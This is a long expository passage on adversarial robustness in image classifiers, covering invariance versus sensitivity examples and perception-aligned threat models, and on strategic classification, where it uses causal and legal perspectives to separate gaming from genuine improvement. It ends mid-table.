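A classifier can respond to a change that doesn't matter, or fail to respond to one that does. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both failures for inputs that the classifier originally gets right. In a sensitivity adversarial example, a change of size at most $\epsilon$ alters the classifier's answer:

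$$f(x') \ne f(x), \qquad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

The definition simply assumes that the true label has stayed the same. In an invariance adversarial example, the true label changes and the classifier's answer doesn't:

$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad O(x') \ne O(x), \qquad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

The new label must be a real class, so a digit scribbled over until nobody can read it doesn't count.

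In the extreme case, a classifier that always gives the same answer has no sensitivity examples and unlimited invariance examples, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) note in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They also describe a less trivial classifier for handwritten digits, which first turns each pixel fully black or fully white, whichever is closer. This step removes most small changes, so the classifier is very robust. But it can also make two grey-toned pictures identical when people read one as a 1 and the other as a 4.

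A classifier can fail by keeping its answer when the true answer changes, or by changing its answer when the true answer stays the same, and testing for only one of these failures can miss the other. Jacobsen and colleagues consider two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, and a classifier that tells them apart by measuring each point's distance from the centre. The classifier's only flaw is that it ignores ten of the dimensions, and it is almost always right on ordinary test points. But an adversary can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only its coordinates in the ignored dimensions, and the classifier will still assign it to the inner sphere. She can also slide a point around the outer sphere until so much of its distance from the centre lies in the ignored dimensions that the classifier assigns it to the inner sphere. An adversary who searches only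 for changed answers will find no failures on the inner sphere.

Choosing a better $\epsilon$ doesn't generally help. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch and a copy with a pineapple pasted over the bird, a change of size 19 in the $p=2$ norm. Random noise of the same size is invisible. A network whose answer stays the same under every change of size 19 will label the pineapple a goldfinch. A network trained only against smaller changes may still misclassify an image after an invisible change.

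### The digit experiment

To find out whether robust networks have this problem, Tramèr and colleagues made invariance examples from MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. For each test digit, a program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the training digits of other classes and searched for one close to the test digit. It then altered the test digit to look more like that one.

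They did this for two norms. With $p=0$, they aimed to change as few pixels as possible. The program grouped the differing pixels into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and used an image-generating network to pick the most convincing result. With $p=\infty$, the program could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. It made 100 examples for each norm and radius, and one researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in a simple image editor.

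Forty people then labelled a mix of these digits and unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a class other than the original. They hardly ever disagreed on the unaltered digits.

| Permitted change | Success, made by a program | Success, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| As few pixels as possible ($p=0$) | 55% | – |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel ($p=\infty$) | 21% | 26% |
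| Up to 0.4 per pixel ($p=\infty$) | 37% | 88% |

The successful $p=0$ attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A change of 0.4 can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and lighten the black background to 0.4, leaving a difference of only 0.2, which makes the 88% less surprising. The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the program missed.

The researchers then gave the successful examples to six networks. An ordinary network gave the new label for 80% of the $p=0$ examples, while five networks designed to resist attacks gave it for between 27% and 58%. On examples with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the ordinary network gave the new label for 51% and the others for between 8% and 27%. These figures come from a few dozen images, and some of the changes were outside what a given network had been built to withstand. But in a separate test, networks agreed with people steadily less often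 as the changes they were trained against grew larger. Even a network trained against changes of 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on invariance examples with changes of 0.3 or more.

One of the strongest defences at the time was certified to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 examples that the program had made at this radius, successful or not, the defence gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only about 60% of the time (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the hand-made examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time, while guessing would get 10%.

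The certificate was mathematically correct, and the network's answer hardly ever changed. Its rate of agreement with people was therefore close to the share of examples on which people's answers also stayed the same. Calling the 87% "accuracy" also assumes that the true label stays the same within the norm ball, which no proof about the network can establish.

Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because, in 2020, MNIST was the only image dataset on which anyone could train networks to withstand large changes. Comparing images pixel by pixel also makes some sense for digits. Many researchers considered robustness on MNIST nearly solved, so the result was a problem for the field's most successful defences.

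### Overly robust features

A network can be insensitive to changes that turn a 3 into a 5 and still classify ordinary digits well, because MNIST contains no such borderline digits. Centring and cleaning up the pictures for the dataset left wide gaps between the classes.

Cleaning a dataset can also create misleading correlations. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fairly good predictor of an 8, and an adversary who can change each pixel by up to 0.4 can't change that number much. The number is presumably a very weak predictor across all the ways people write digits. They call such a feature overly robust because it still predicts the dataset's label after changes large enough to alter the true class.

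A simplified version of their mathematical example has two features. The first, $x_1$, is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and its sign is the true label. The second, $x_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$. In general, $x_2$ matches the label only 50.5% of the time, so it barely helps predict it, but in the cleaned dataset it matches 99% of the time. Suppose a designer wants a classifier that withstands shifts of up to 0.99 in each feature. A rule based on $x_1$ fails, since a shift of just over 0.5 reverses its sign. A rule based on $x_2$ gets 99% of the dataset right under every permitted shift. The designer will therefore choose $x_2$, but an adversary can then change the true label by shifting $x_1$ without changing the rule's output.

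Training against an adversary can favour a spurious feature over the one that defines the target. Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse, where a small permitted change destroyed the value of useful evidence. A designer can therefore err by permitting too many changes or too few.

### Photographs

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove that for any classifier of $n$-by-$n$ images, and every class but one, a small change can move almost any image out of its class. In the $p=2$ norm, the size of the change grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, while the distance between two random images grows like $n$. The theorem covers every possible classifier, including an oracle that is always right, so small changes can also alter an image's true class. However, it counts all possible images, and nearly all of those look like static, so we can conclude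 little from it about photographs.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested people on photographs of nine classes of animals. They used an adversarially trained network to find changes of up to 30 in the $p=2$ norm, then showed each altered picture for 0.2 seconds. About 90% of the answers no longer named the original class. When the researchers aimed for a particular new class, people named it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. Changes of the same size computed from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

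Whether an attack alters the true label depends partly on the network it targets, even though the norm ball contains the same pictures for every network. Changes that people can't see are enough to fool an ordinary network, so an attack on it usually makes only those changes. To fool a robust network, an attack often has to add or remove something visible.

This problem already arises at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.7% of the 10,000 test pictures, a record at the time. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 altered pictures that the network misclassified. The team judged 727 of these invalid because too few raters could recognise the original class.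 For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

If the raters would have got all the other pictures right, people would score about 90% on this test, so a network that saw exactly as people do would appear to fail on a tenth of the pictures. Removing the invalid pictures raises the estimate for people to 96% and the network's score to 79.5%. This evidence is thin because it comes from only three raters on one team. They also made some mistakes on the unaltered pictures, so the attack did not cause all of the shortfall.

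*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar cases from a dataset with 100 classes. After a change of at most 8/255, both the network and human observers mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. Benchmarks still count these as successful attacks.

Researchers have paid less attention to the opposite failure, where the picture changes and the network's answer stays the same. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes of this sort and calls it an open question whether training against small changes helps. On digits, such training made the failure worse.

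### Why a distance that matches the oracle is hard to build

An obvious remedy is to replace the norm with a better measure of similarity. Tramèr and colleagues define a distance $d$ as aligned with the oracle if every input in the same class as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any input in another class:

$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever } O(x_1) = O(x) \text{ and } O(x_2) \ne O(x).$$

They prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Someone who had one for digits could take ten labelled examples, one of each digit, and give any new picture the label of the nearest example. If the picture is a 7, the example of a 7 must be closer than the other nine, so the label is always right. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define the distance as 0 between two pictures of the same class and 1 between any others, and this distance is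 aligned.

A designer who could write down the ideal perturbation set would therefore have no need to train a classifier. (Miller and colleagues prove a parallel result for incentives.)

The requirement is very strict, though. It covers all inputs, so every picture of a cat must be closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of a dog. A threat model doesn't have to meet this requirement to be useful. It is easy to choose a set so small that no change in it alters the true label, and a classifier can be usefully robust within that set. The proof shows only that there is no easy way to find a set that contains every harmless change and no others.

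Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also conclude, from measurements, that robustness requires something close to human perception. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Across 18 networks, the pictures varied in fewer directions when the network was more robust, but even the best network accepted vastly more pictures as members of a class than people would.

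Real photographs are an imperfect stand-in for everything people would call a cat, since people also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures. But the samples include noise that a network classifies as a cat with high confidence, which is clearly wrong even without a precise measure of human perception.

### Attempts to keep the true label fixed

The simplest reply is to permit only smaller changes. This makes truth proximity more plausible, but it excludes many changes that a real attacker could make without altering the label. A single radius is also too large for some pictures and too small for others. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) measures the size of a change according to the picture and the direction of the change. It estimates the boundaries between classes from the training data, so it can treat a change towards another class as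 more serious than an equally long change in a harmless direction. This seems a sensible compromise, but the measure can only be as good as that estimate, as we would expect from the hardness proof.

Others use perceptual distances, which compare two pictures by a network's internal values and which researchers have checked against people's judgments of similarity. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, used one to train networks against changes of up to 16/255, where some altered pictures keep their true class and others don't. Ordinary adversarial training handles this mix badly. With one standard method, doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute such losses to conflicts in training, as when a picture that now looks partly like a deer is still labeled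 "frog".

Once the changes become large, their method alternates between two kinds of example. In the first, the attack must keep the perceptual distance small, so the true label is probably unchanged, and the network is trained to keep its prediction. In the second, the attack can make the picture resemble another class, and the network is trained to give a prediction partway between its predictions for the original and for an even more altered copy. They report better results than earlier defences at both radii. But the method uses the network's own predictions in place of the oracle's, because asking people during training would be far too expensive.

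*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) points out that perceptual distances can be attacked like any other network. An adversary may find a change that is obvious to people but tiny according to the distance. The paper addresses this by computing the distance with a robust network. Addepalli and colleagues had similarly found that their distance separated label-changing pictures from the rest only when they based it on an adversarially trained network. Designers who use such a distance to decide which changes a new network should withstand therefore need a fairly robust network first.

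Data augmentation instead adds copies of the training examples, altered in ways known to leave the label unchanged, such as rotating a 3 slightly. In the two-feature example, adding copies with random values of $x_2$ would break the link between $x_2$ and the label and force the classifier to use $x_1$. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on rotated and shifted digits as well as small changes to the pixels, the networks agreed with people more often on invariance examples. However, networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

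The most direct way to check whether a change alters the true label is to ask people. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns and got more than 93% right at every level of difficulty, which the paper takes as confirmation that the attack doesn't change the true label. That is reasonable evidence for most of the pictures, though there were only 25 per level and the ten classes were easy to tell apart. The question also matters. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people whether pictures had been altered, using changes from 1/255 to 8/255. People may well notice a change that doesn't affect the class, so their answers don't show whether the label is still right.

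Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the benchmark any picture that an attack can make invalid. But their list comes from attacks on their own network, and attacks on a different network will produce different pictures, which someone would also have to check.

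## Telling gaming from improvement by its causal effect

A permitted change that alters the true label is a nuisance for the designer of an image classifier, but an employer may welcome one, such as an applicant practising until she can do the job. To distinguish such changes from gaming, we need to know which changes people will make in response to a decision rule and how those changes affect the target.

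### Best responses

Most work on strategic classification assumes that people know the decision rule and do whatever leaves them best off. Suppose that the applicant with a score of 3, who needs two more points, values an invitation at 30 hours of her time, and that her hours of practice come from a supervised log. Twenty spelling corrections would take her 10 hours, the weekend course 16 and the extra practice 200. The corrections would leave her 20 hours ahead, the course 14 ahead and the practice 170 behind, so she sends in the corrections. If the company stopped accepting spelling corrections, she would take the course.

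Miller and colleagues write this choice as

$$a^* \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \big[f(x+a) - c(a;x)\big].$$

Here $x$ stands for her features, $\mathcal{A}$ for the actions open to her, and $a^*$ for her best response. $f(x+a)$ is her benefit from the decision after she changes her features by $a$, and $c(a;x)$ is the cost to her of that change. Costs limit her changes much as the bounds of a perturbation set would. She could practise for another 200 hours, but a designer who knows her costs can ignore that possibility.

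### Improvement as an effect on the target

In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe a program that estimates a man's health from his food purchases and his Fitbit activity tracker. If he starts to exercise and eat well, both the estimate and his health improve. If he buys carrots without eating them and puts the Fitbit on his dog while he watches television, only the estimate improves, which they call gaming.

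Miller and colleagues turn this distinction into a formula. The improvement that a rule $f$ brings about is

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{X := x+a^*}\big] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

The first term is the average of the target if everyone makes their best response to the rule, and its subscript marks an intervention on the features that each person changes. The second term is the average when nobody responds. If $I(f)$ is positive, the rule incentivises improvement, and otherwise it incentivises gaming. The idea comes from medical statistics, with exposure to the rule as the treatment and improvement as its average effect on the target.

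If every applicant responds to the hiring formula with spelling corrections that teach them nothing, $I(f)$ is zero. The same formula and responses would give a positive $I(f)$ if the corrections taught them to program.

### A score that uses only a symptom

It would be convenient if a rule incentivised gaming exactly when it used features that don't cause the target. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample, which we can read as a simplified version of the hiring case. Let $x$ be practice, $Y$ skill and $z$ contributions, with

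$$x := U_X, \qquad Y := x + U_Y, \qquad z := Y + U_Z,$$

where the $U$ terms are independent and average zero. The company's score is simply $z$, so it uses a symptom and nothing else. Applicants can change practice by $a_x$ and contributions by $a_z$, at a cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^{\top}Ca = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(C_{11}a_x^2 + 2C_{12}a_xa_z + C_{22}a_z^2\big).$$

$C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ determine the cost of changing each feature alone, and $C_{12}$ determines how changing one affects the cost of changing the other. When $C_{12}$ is negative, the cost of raising both features together is less than the sum of the costs of raising each alone.

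An applicant maximizes $a_z$ minus this cost. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $C_{11}a_x + C_{12}a_z = 0$ and $C_{12}a_x + C_{22}a_z = 1$. Miller and colleagues assume that $C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2 = 1$, so the solution is $a_x = -C_{12}$ and $a_z = C_{11}$. Skill moves one for one with practice, so $I(f) = -C_{12}$.

| $C_{11}$, $C_{12}$, $C_{22}$ | Change in practice | Change in contributions (the score) | Change in skill |
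|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 2, +1, 1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

In the first row, practice makes contributing easier. Raising contributions by 2 takes an applicant 2 units of effort without practising, but only 1 if she also raises practice by 1. In the second row, changing one doesn't affect the effort needed to change the other, so she has no reason to practise. The third row describes people who are short of time. Raising contributions by 2 again takes 2 units of effort by itself, but only 1 if she also cuts her practice.

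The score and the causal graph are the same in every row, but the rule incentivises improvement in the first row and gaming in the other two. Using a non-causal feature therefore doesn't by itself make a rule gameable, though it can still be a worse choice than using a cause. If the company could score practice directly, skill would rise by 1 in all three rows, whereas scoring the symptom raises it that much only in the first.

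Miller and colleagues let applicants pick the final value of each feature separately, so extra practice doesn't lead to more contributions unless the applicant also chooses to make them. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) lets a change affect everything downstream, so an applicant who practises becomes more skilled and then contributes more without separate effort. The paper studies the same chain with $z := \alpha Y + U_Z$, a limit on $a_x^2 + a_z^2$, and no interaction between the costs.

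A unit of practice now adds $\alpha$ to the score, while a unit of direct change to contributions adds 1, so applicants divide their changes in the ratio $\alpha$ to 1. If the limit is 1, skill rises by 0.10 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, by 0.71 when $\alpha$ is 1 and by 0.995 when $\alpha$ is 10. No rule could raise it by more than 1. In Miller and colleagues' version, costs that don't interact produce no improvement, whatever $\alpha$ is.

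The second version seems closer to how people succeed. Yan and colleagues give the example of PhD admissions, where letters of recommendation are an effect of research ability. Applicants can't easily change their letters directly, and the easiest way to get better ones may be to do better research.

They also find that symptoms can create a trade-off between accuracy and improvement. When every feature is a direct or indirect cause of the target, a single rule is both the most accurate after people respond and the best for improvement. Including symptoms makes predictions better because they carry extra information about the target, such as talent that no measured cause accounts for, but it may also draw effort away from the causes. In some versions of the chain, every highly accurate rule yields almost no improvement, but in others a rule that uses only the symptom comes close to the best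 for both accuracy and improvement.

### Why designing for improvement requires causal knowledge

Suppose the company had a method that worked for any target. Given the company's records and how hard each change would be for applicants, it would return either a rule that raises the target on average or a correct report that no such rule exists. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with such a method could use it to find the direction of the arrows in a causal graph.

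Suppose the company knows that either contributions directly affect skill or skill directly affects contributions, but not which. It tells the consultant that changing contributions costs applicants nothing, and that any other change costs more than an invitation is worth. Applicants with those costs would change only their contributions. If contributing builds skill, some rule that rewards the right number of contributions will raise skill, so the method has to return a rule that works. If skill leads to contributions, no rule can raise skill, so the method has to report failure. From either result, the company learns the direction of the link, and it can repeat the exercise for every other link in the graph.

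Records alone can't generally settle these directions, so anyone who reliably designs rules that bring about improvement must be getting causal knowledge from somewhere.

The proof assumes that the company already knows which quantities are directly linked, and that the graph has no loops and no hidden common causes. The university feature would therefore fit only if the company had also measured applicants' backgrounds. The proof also assumes that, for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. Miller and colleagues show that this last condition holds for a broad family of models in which each quantity is a function of its causes plus independent noise, but it can fail elsewhere. For example, if $Y = \varepsilon X$ and $\varepsilon$ averages zero, changing $X$ changes the spread of $Y$ but not its average, so the method would return failure even though $X$ causes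 $Y$.

They apply the same argument to costs. Some models of strategic behaviour assume that a change costs more the more it improves the target, and that a change that doesn't improve it is free. A company working out such costs from its data would have to decide whether contributions are free, which amounts to deciding whether they cause skill.

The theorem concerns methods that work for every target and every set of costs. A company can still find a good rule by luck, or because someone there understands programmers. Miller and colleagues say these are not hardness results as such, since experiments can supply information that records lack.

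Yan and colleagues propose using the decision rules as the experiments. An institution scores people on one feature at a time, sees which quantities shift when people respond, and infers the arrows of the causal graph from the pattern. With $n$ features this takes $n$ rules. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that the people being scored already know the graph, and that the first small change to any feature takes almost no effort. Their admissions example has five features, so a committee with one intake a year would need five years, and in one of those years it would select students on test scores alone.

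In one simple case, an institution doesn't need the causal graph. If all relationships and costs are linear and people can change $k$ features, there are only $2k$ possible responses across all rules. The institution can try enough rules to see every response, measure how each one affects the target, and then choose the rule it prefers.

### Averages and matters of degree

The causal definition classifies rules as incentivising either gaming or improvement, sometimes with odd results. A rule that invites everyone born in March changes nobody's features, so its $I(f)$ is zero and it counts as incentivising gaming, although nobody has gamed it. A rule that raises skill very slightly counts as incentivising improvement, even if it also gives people a lot of undeserved credit.

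Bambauer and Zarsky's wording is even stricter, because for them gaming causes no change in the target at all. They soften this in a footnote, saying they would disregard any small improvement the tricks made to the man's health, because it would be trivial compared with the improvement in his estimate.

Comparing the two changes in this way gives a different picture of the table above. Before anyone responds, the average score equals average skill. Afterwards, it exceeds average skill by 1 in the first row, by 1 in the second and by 3 in the third. The first rule incentivises improvement and the second incentivises gaming, but the two scores now overstate skill by the same amount. $I(f)$ measures what the rule does for people's skill. The gap measures how wrong the score has become, which is closer to what most people mean by a classifier that is easy to game. A company might reasonably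 accept a large gap in return for better programmers, or refuse it because it needs to know whom to hire this month. (Had it scored practice, there would have been no gap in any row.)

### People who can't foresee the result

In the best-response model, people know their own features and exactly how an action will change them. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a student preparing for an exam doesn't know what mark she would get now or will get later, and has only a rough idea of how people like her tend to do. The price of cheating also doesn't depend on how far her mark moves, since an impostor who sits the exam for her charges about the same fee regardless.

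In this model, an unqualified person imitates qualified people in one of two ways. If she cheats, her mark comes from the same distribution as qualified people's marks, but she stays unqualified, and with probability $\epsilon$ the institution catches and rejects her. If she studies, she becomes qualified with probability $q$. Otherwise she stays unqualified, though her mark tends to be somewhat better than before.

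Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the pass mark is reached by 80% of qualified people, 20% of unqualified people, and 40% of those who studied but did not become qualified. If the institution catches a quarter of the cheats, a cheat gets in with probability $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. If studying works half the time, a student who studies gets in with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$. Both options raise an unqualified student's chances from 20% to 60%, so she will pick whichever is easier for her. If the institution catches half of the cheats instead, cheating raises her chances to only 40%.

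An institution can also alter the mix of gaming and improvement by moving the pass mark, without changing the exam itself. Xie and colleagues prove that when $q + \epsilon$ is at least 1, raising the mark always makes cheating more common. When the sum is below 1, as in the example, cheating becomes more common and then less common as the mark rises, because hardly anybody reaches a very high mark, whether they cheat or improve.

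In this model, average improvement can be positive even when most people cheat. Suppose 95% of unqualified people cheat and 5% study, and half of those who study become qualified. The qualified share of this group rises from zero to 2.5%, and nobody becomes less qualified. $I(f)$ is therefore positive, and the exam counts as incentivising improvement even though 19 out of 20 people cheated. Miller and colleagues also define improvement separately for people with the same observed features, but that wouldn't help here, because the cheats differ from the others in a private cost that the institution can't see.

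The student who studies and gets a higher mark without becoming more qualified is also a difficult case. Anyone who looks only at the outcome would class her with the cheats. But studying makes students more qualified half the time, so its expected effect is good. A definition based on expected effects therefore treats studying fairly as a policy, but we can't use it to sort individual students into honest and dishonest after the results come in.

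### Assuming that the observed link survives

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, try to do without a list of causal features, because institutions often lack the knowledge to draw one up. They write $\eta(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ for the share of people with features $x$ who have the good outcome in the original data. They assume that this relationship still holds after people change their features, so a person who moves from $x$ to $x'$ has the good outcome with probability $\eta(x')$, just like people who were at $x'$ from the start.

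The model otherwise resembles the hiring formula. The score is a weighted sum, and raising a feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit. A person's best response is to raise only the feature that adds the most to the score per unit of effort, and to stop exactly at the cut-off. If that takes more effort than acceptance is worth, she does nothing. Since $\eta$ never falls as a feature rises, no response in this model can make anyone less qualified.

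The invented figures from the hiring case show how strong the assumption is. If everyone responds by reaching ten contributions, the assumption implies that the share of skilled applicants rises from 50% to 89%, the share among those who already had ten. That would require about 86% of the unskilled people who had too few contributions to learn to program by making the ones they lacked. If contributions are only a symptom of skill, the share stays at 50%.

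The model treats every feature as a cause, so it doesn't need a list of causal features. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about older work in which a person's true quality is a fixed function of her features, and call this the strongest possible causal model. Shrivastava and colleagues defend their assumption for features that represent skills or substantive credentials and not "mere signals". That restriction is sensible, but deciding which features are mere signals takes the same sort of knowledge that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

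Their experiments can't show whether the link survives, because the researchers simulated people's responses and drew the new outcomes on the assumption that it does. In the simulation on one set of US income data, 2,640 people changed their features in response to a rule trained with the researchers' method, and 2,310 of them improved. Under a rival method that anticipates only gaming, 794 people changed their features and 725 improved. These figures show that the method works well if the link survives. The researchers leave causal models that separate genuine improvement from gaming to future work.

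*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) goes to the other extreme and keeps the label fixed whatever people do. It treats a person's true qualification as depending on both her present features and her ability to change them. A student's label can therefore already reflect her ability to study hard, so it doesn't change when she studies. The same month of study counts as improvement for Miller and colleagues and as no change for Cohen and colleagues, though they don't disagree about what studying does. Miller and colleagues' label measures what she can do now, while Cohen and colleagues' also includes what she could become able to do.

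### Who decides what is legitimate

A causal analysis can begin only after someone has chosen the target, usually the people who run the system. Even then, calling an action gaming need not mean that it is wrong. Bambauer and Zarsky use the word neutrally, and think that people may game a system for any motive from the parasitic to the noble. Their examples include sober drivers who take a longer route on New Year's Eve to avoid police checkpoints. When police were rumoured to be using Facebook to identify protesters at Standing Rock in 2016, more than a million people falsely checked in there, which hid the protesters who had checked in from the site. The false check-ins were gaming because they made the data useless for identifying who was present without changing who was there, yet many people would admire them.

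Bambauer and Zarsky argue that gaming affects four values that can conflict. It can give people more control over how others judge them, but it usually makes the judgments less accurate, it favours those with the time, money and willingness to do it, and it takes effort from both the people judged and those judging them. They also suspect that people are quicker to see gaming as cheating, rather than shrewdness, when the person doing it is poor instead of rich.

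According to Bambauer and Zarsky, US law has no consistent policy on gaming. It makes gaming easier where it requires institutions to explain their decisions or limits the information they may collect. In tax and criminal investigation, it makes gaming harder by compelling people to disclose the truth or forbidding them to avoid scrutiny. Bambauer and Zarsky don't rank the four values, so their account is more useful for seeing which values a law sacrifices than for choosing between laws.

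In credit scoring, a small difference in the target can determine whether an action counts as gaming or improvement. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming when people who hope to buy a home start using credit cards and paying them off, because this builds a record without making them more responsible. Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *When Users Control the Algorithms*, say that people who pay off debt to become more creditworthy are controlling their score without gaming it. The two actions differ slightly, but even the same action could be classified either way. Clearing a debt leaves a borrower more money to repay the next loan, so it counts as improvement if the target is her ability to repay, but it may not if the target is a settled habit of responsibility.

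According to Burrell and colleagues, US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse a loan, partly so that borrowers learn how to get a different result. Another rule forbids lenders to refuse people because of characteristics such as race or religion, which people may be unable to change or should not have to. These rules don't follow the causal definition, because they give a borrower the right to know what counted against her whether or not changing it would make her more likely to repay. If the reason was a short credit history, for example, she might open an account she has no use for.

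Institutions often object that such openness invites gaming, but *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, argues that people can game decision-making algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even when institutions disclose a lot. The article says the danger depends partly on how closely the measured features follow what ought to decide the outcome, and on how easily people can alter them. The hiring formula is vulnerable on both counts, since a weekend course has little to do with skill and is easy to take.

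Web search has a less settled target. A search engine ranks pages by relevance, which nobody outside the company can check as a bank can check repayment. Gillespie (2017) describes search engines as making "implicitly political distinctions" between genuine patterns of participation and tactical imitations of them. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises Ziewitz's fieldwork on the ethics of consultants in the UK who help websites rise in the results. These consultants have to work out where acceptable optimisation ends, and the boundary keeps moving. Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Shady Cultures* notes that search engine operators generally tolerate the trade but will penalise or remove a site if they think it has gone too far. The trade publication Search Engine Journal adds that each search engine sets its own standard, so one may accept a technique that another forbids.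 Whether a change to a page counts as optimisation or manipulation can therefore depend on the search engine.

Burrell and colleagues studied the question from the perspective of people an algorithm sorts. They collected 8,875 tweets about the "Twitter algorithm", posted between September 2018 and January 2019, and analysed 718 of them in detail. Many users were trying to control the algorithm, for example to find a wider audience, manage the boundaries of a community or resist what they saw as the platform's intrusions. Burrell and colleagues consider many of these reasons well justified, but they also found users who used this control unjustly against others. They make no claim about how common justified and unjust uses are, and people who tweet about an algorithm are unlikely to be typical users.

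They object that technical definitions of gaming focus on harm to the classifier, which is the platform's concern, and leave out how control benefits users. Miller and colleagues accept the point, writing that people usually judge an adaptation good or bad from the system operator's point of view, and that control over a decision rule can be legitimate whether their framework classes it as gaming or improvement.

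## Decision rules that expect people to respond

An institution that expects people to respond to its decision rule can account for their responses when it chooses the rule. It first has to know whether the responses will be gaming or improvement, because the two call for different rules.

### The publish-then-adapt game

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might count books when it selects students. Parents who heard of this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce what became the standard model of the problem.

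In the model, the institution moves first by publishing a rule $f$. A person with features $x$ sees the rule and chooses her best response, $\Delta(x)$. She gets 1 if the rule accepts her and −1 if it rejects her, minus the cost of the change, so she changes her features only if the cheapest way in costs less than 2. The institution wants to maximise

$$P\big[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\big],$$

where $h$ gives the true answer. The true answer here is the one for her original features, so the model treats every change as gaming.

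Economists call this a Stackelberg game, where one player commits to a move before the other responds. The institution's best rule is the one that gives the best results after people respond, even though that rule may fit its old records badly.

The difficulty of finding that rule depends on the costs. Suppose every set of features has a price $g$, regardless of how a person acquired it, so that moving from $x$ to $x'$ costs $\max\{0,\, g(x') - g(x)\}$. Going from 50 books to 100 then costs the price of 50 books. A family can get in whenever the price of the cheapest accepted set of features is less than 2 above the price of its own. Any published rule therefore ends up accepting the families whose features are priced above some threshold, and the institution only has to choose that threshold. This makes the problem easy, but it also means that no rule can separate two families whose features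 have the same price, even if their children do very differently at school.

Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard for more general cost functions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which studies predictions that change what they predict, also describes finding the best rule as intractable.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what a spammer would lose by changing each part of a review. Removing a link to malware, for instance, defeats the review's purpose. With even a little gaming, their rule did better than a standard classifier, including when those estimates were quite inaccurate.

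### Raising the cut-off

Suppose applicants can do a job if they have at least 60 points on a test, and each applicant will raise their score by up to 10 points if that gets them hired. The table shows what happens with 100 applicants whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

| Cut-off | Added points | Accepted | Accepted but unable to do the job | Able to do the job afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
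| 60 | Empty | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 70 | Empty | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | Real skill | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 70 | Real skill | 40 | 0 | 40 |

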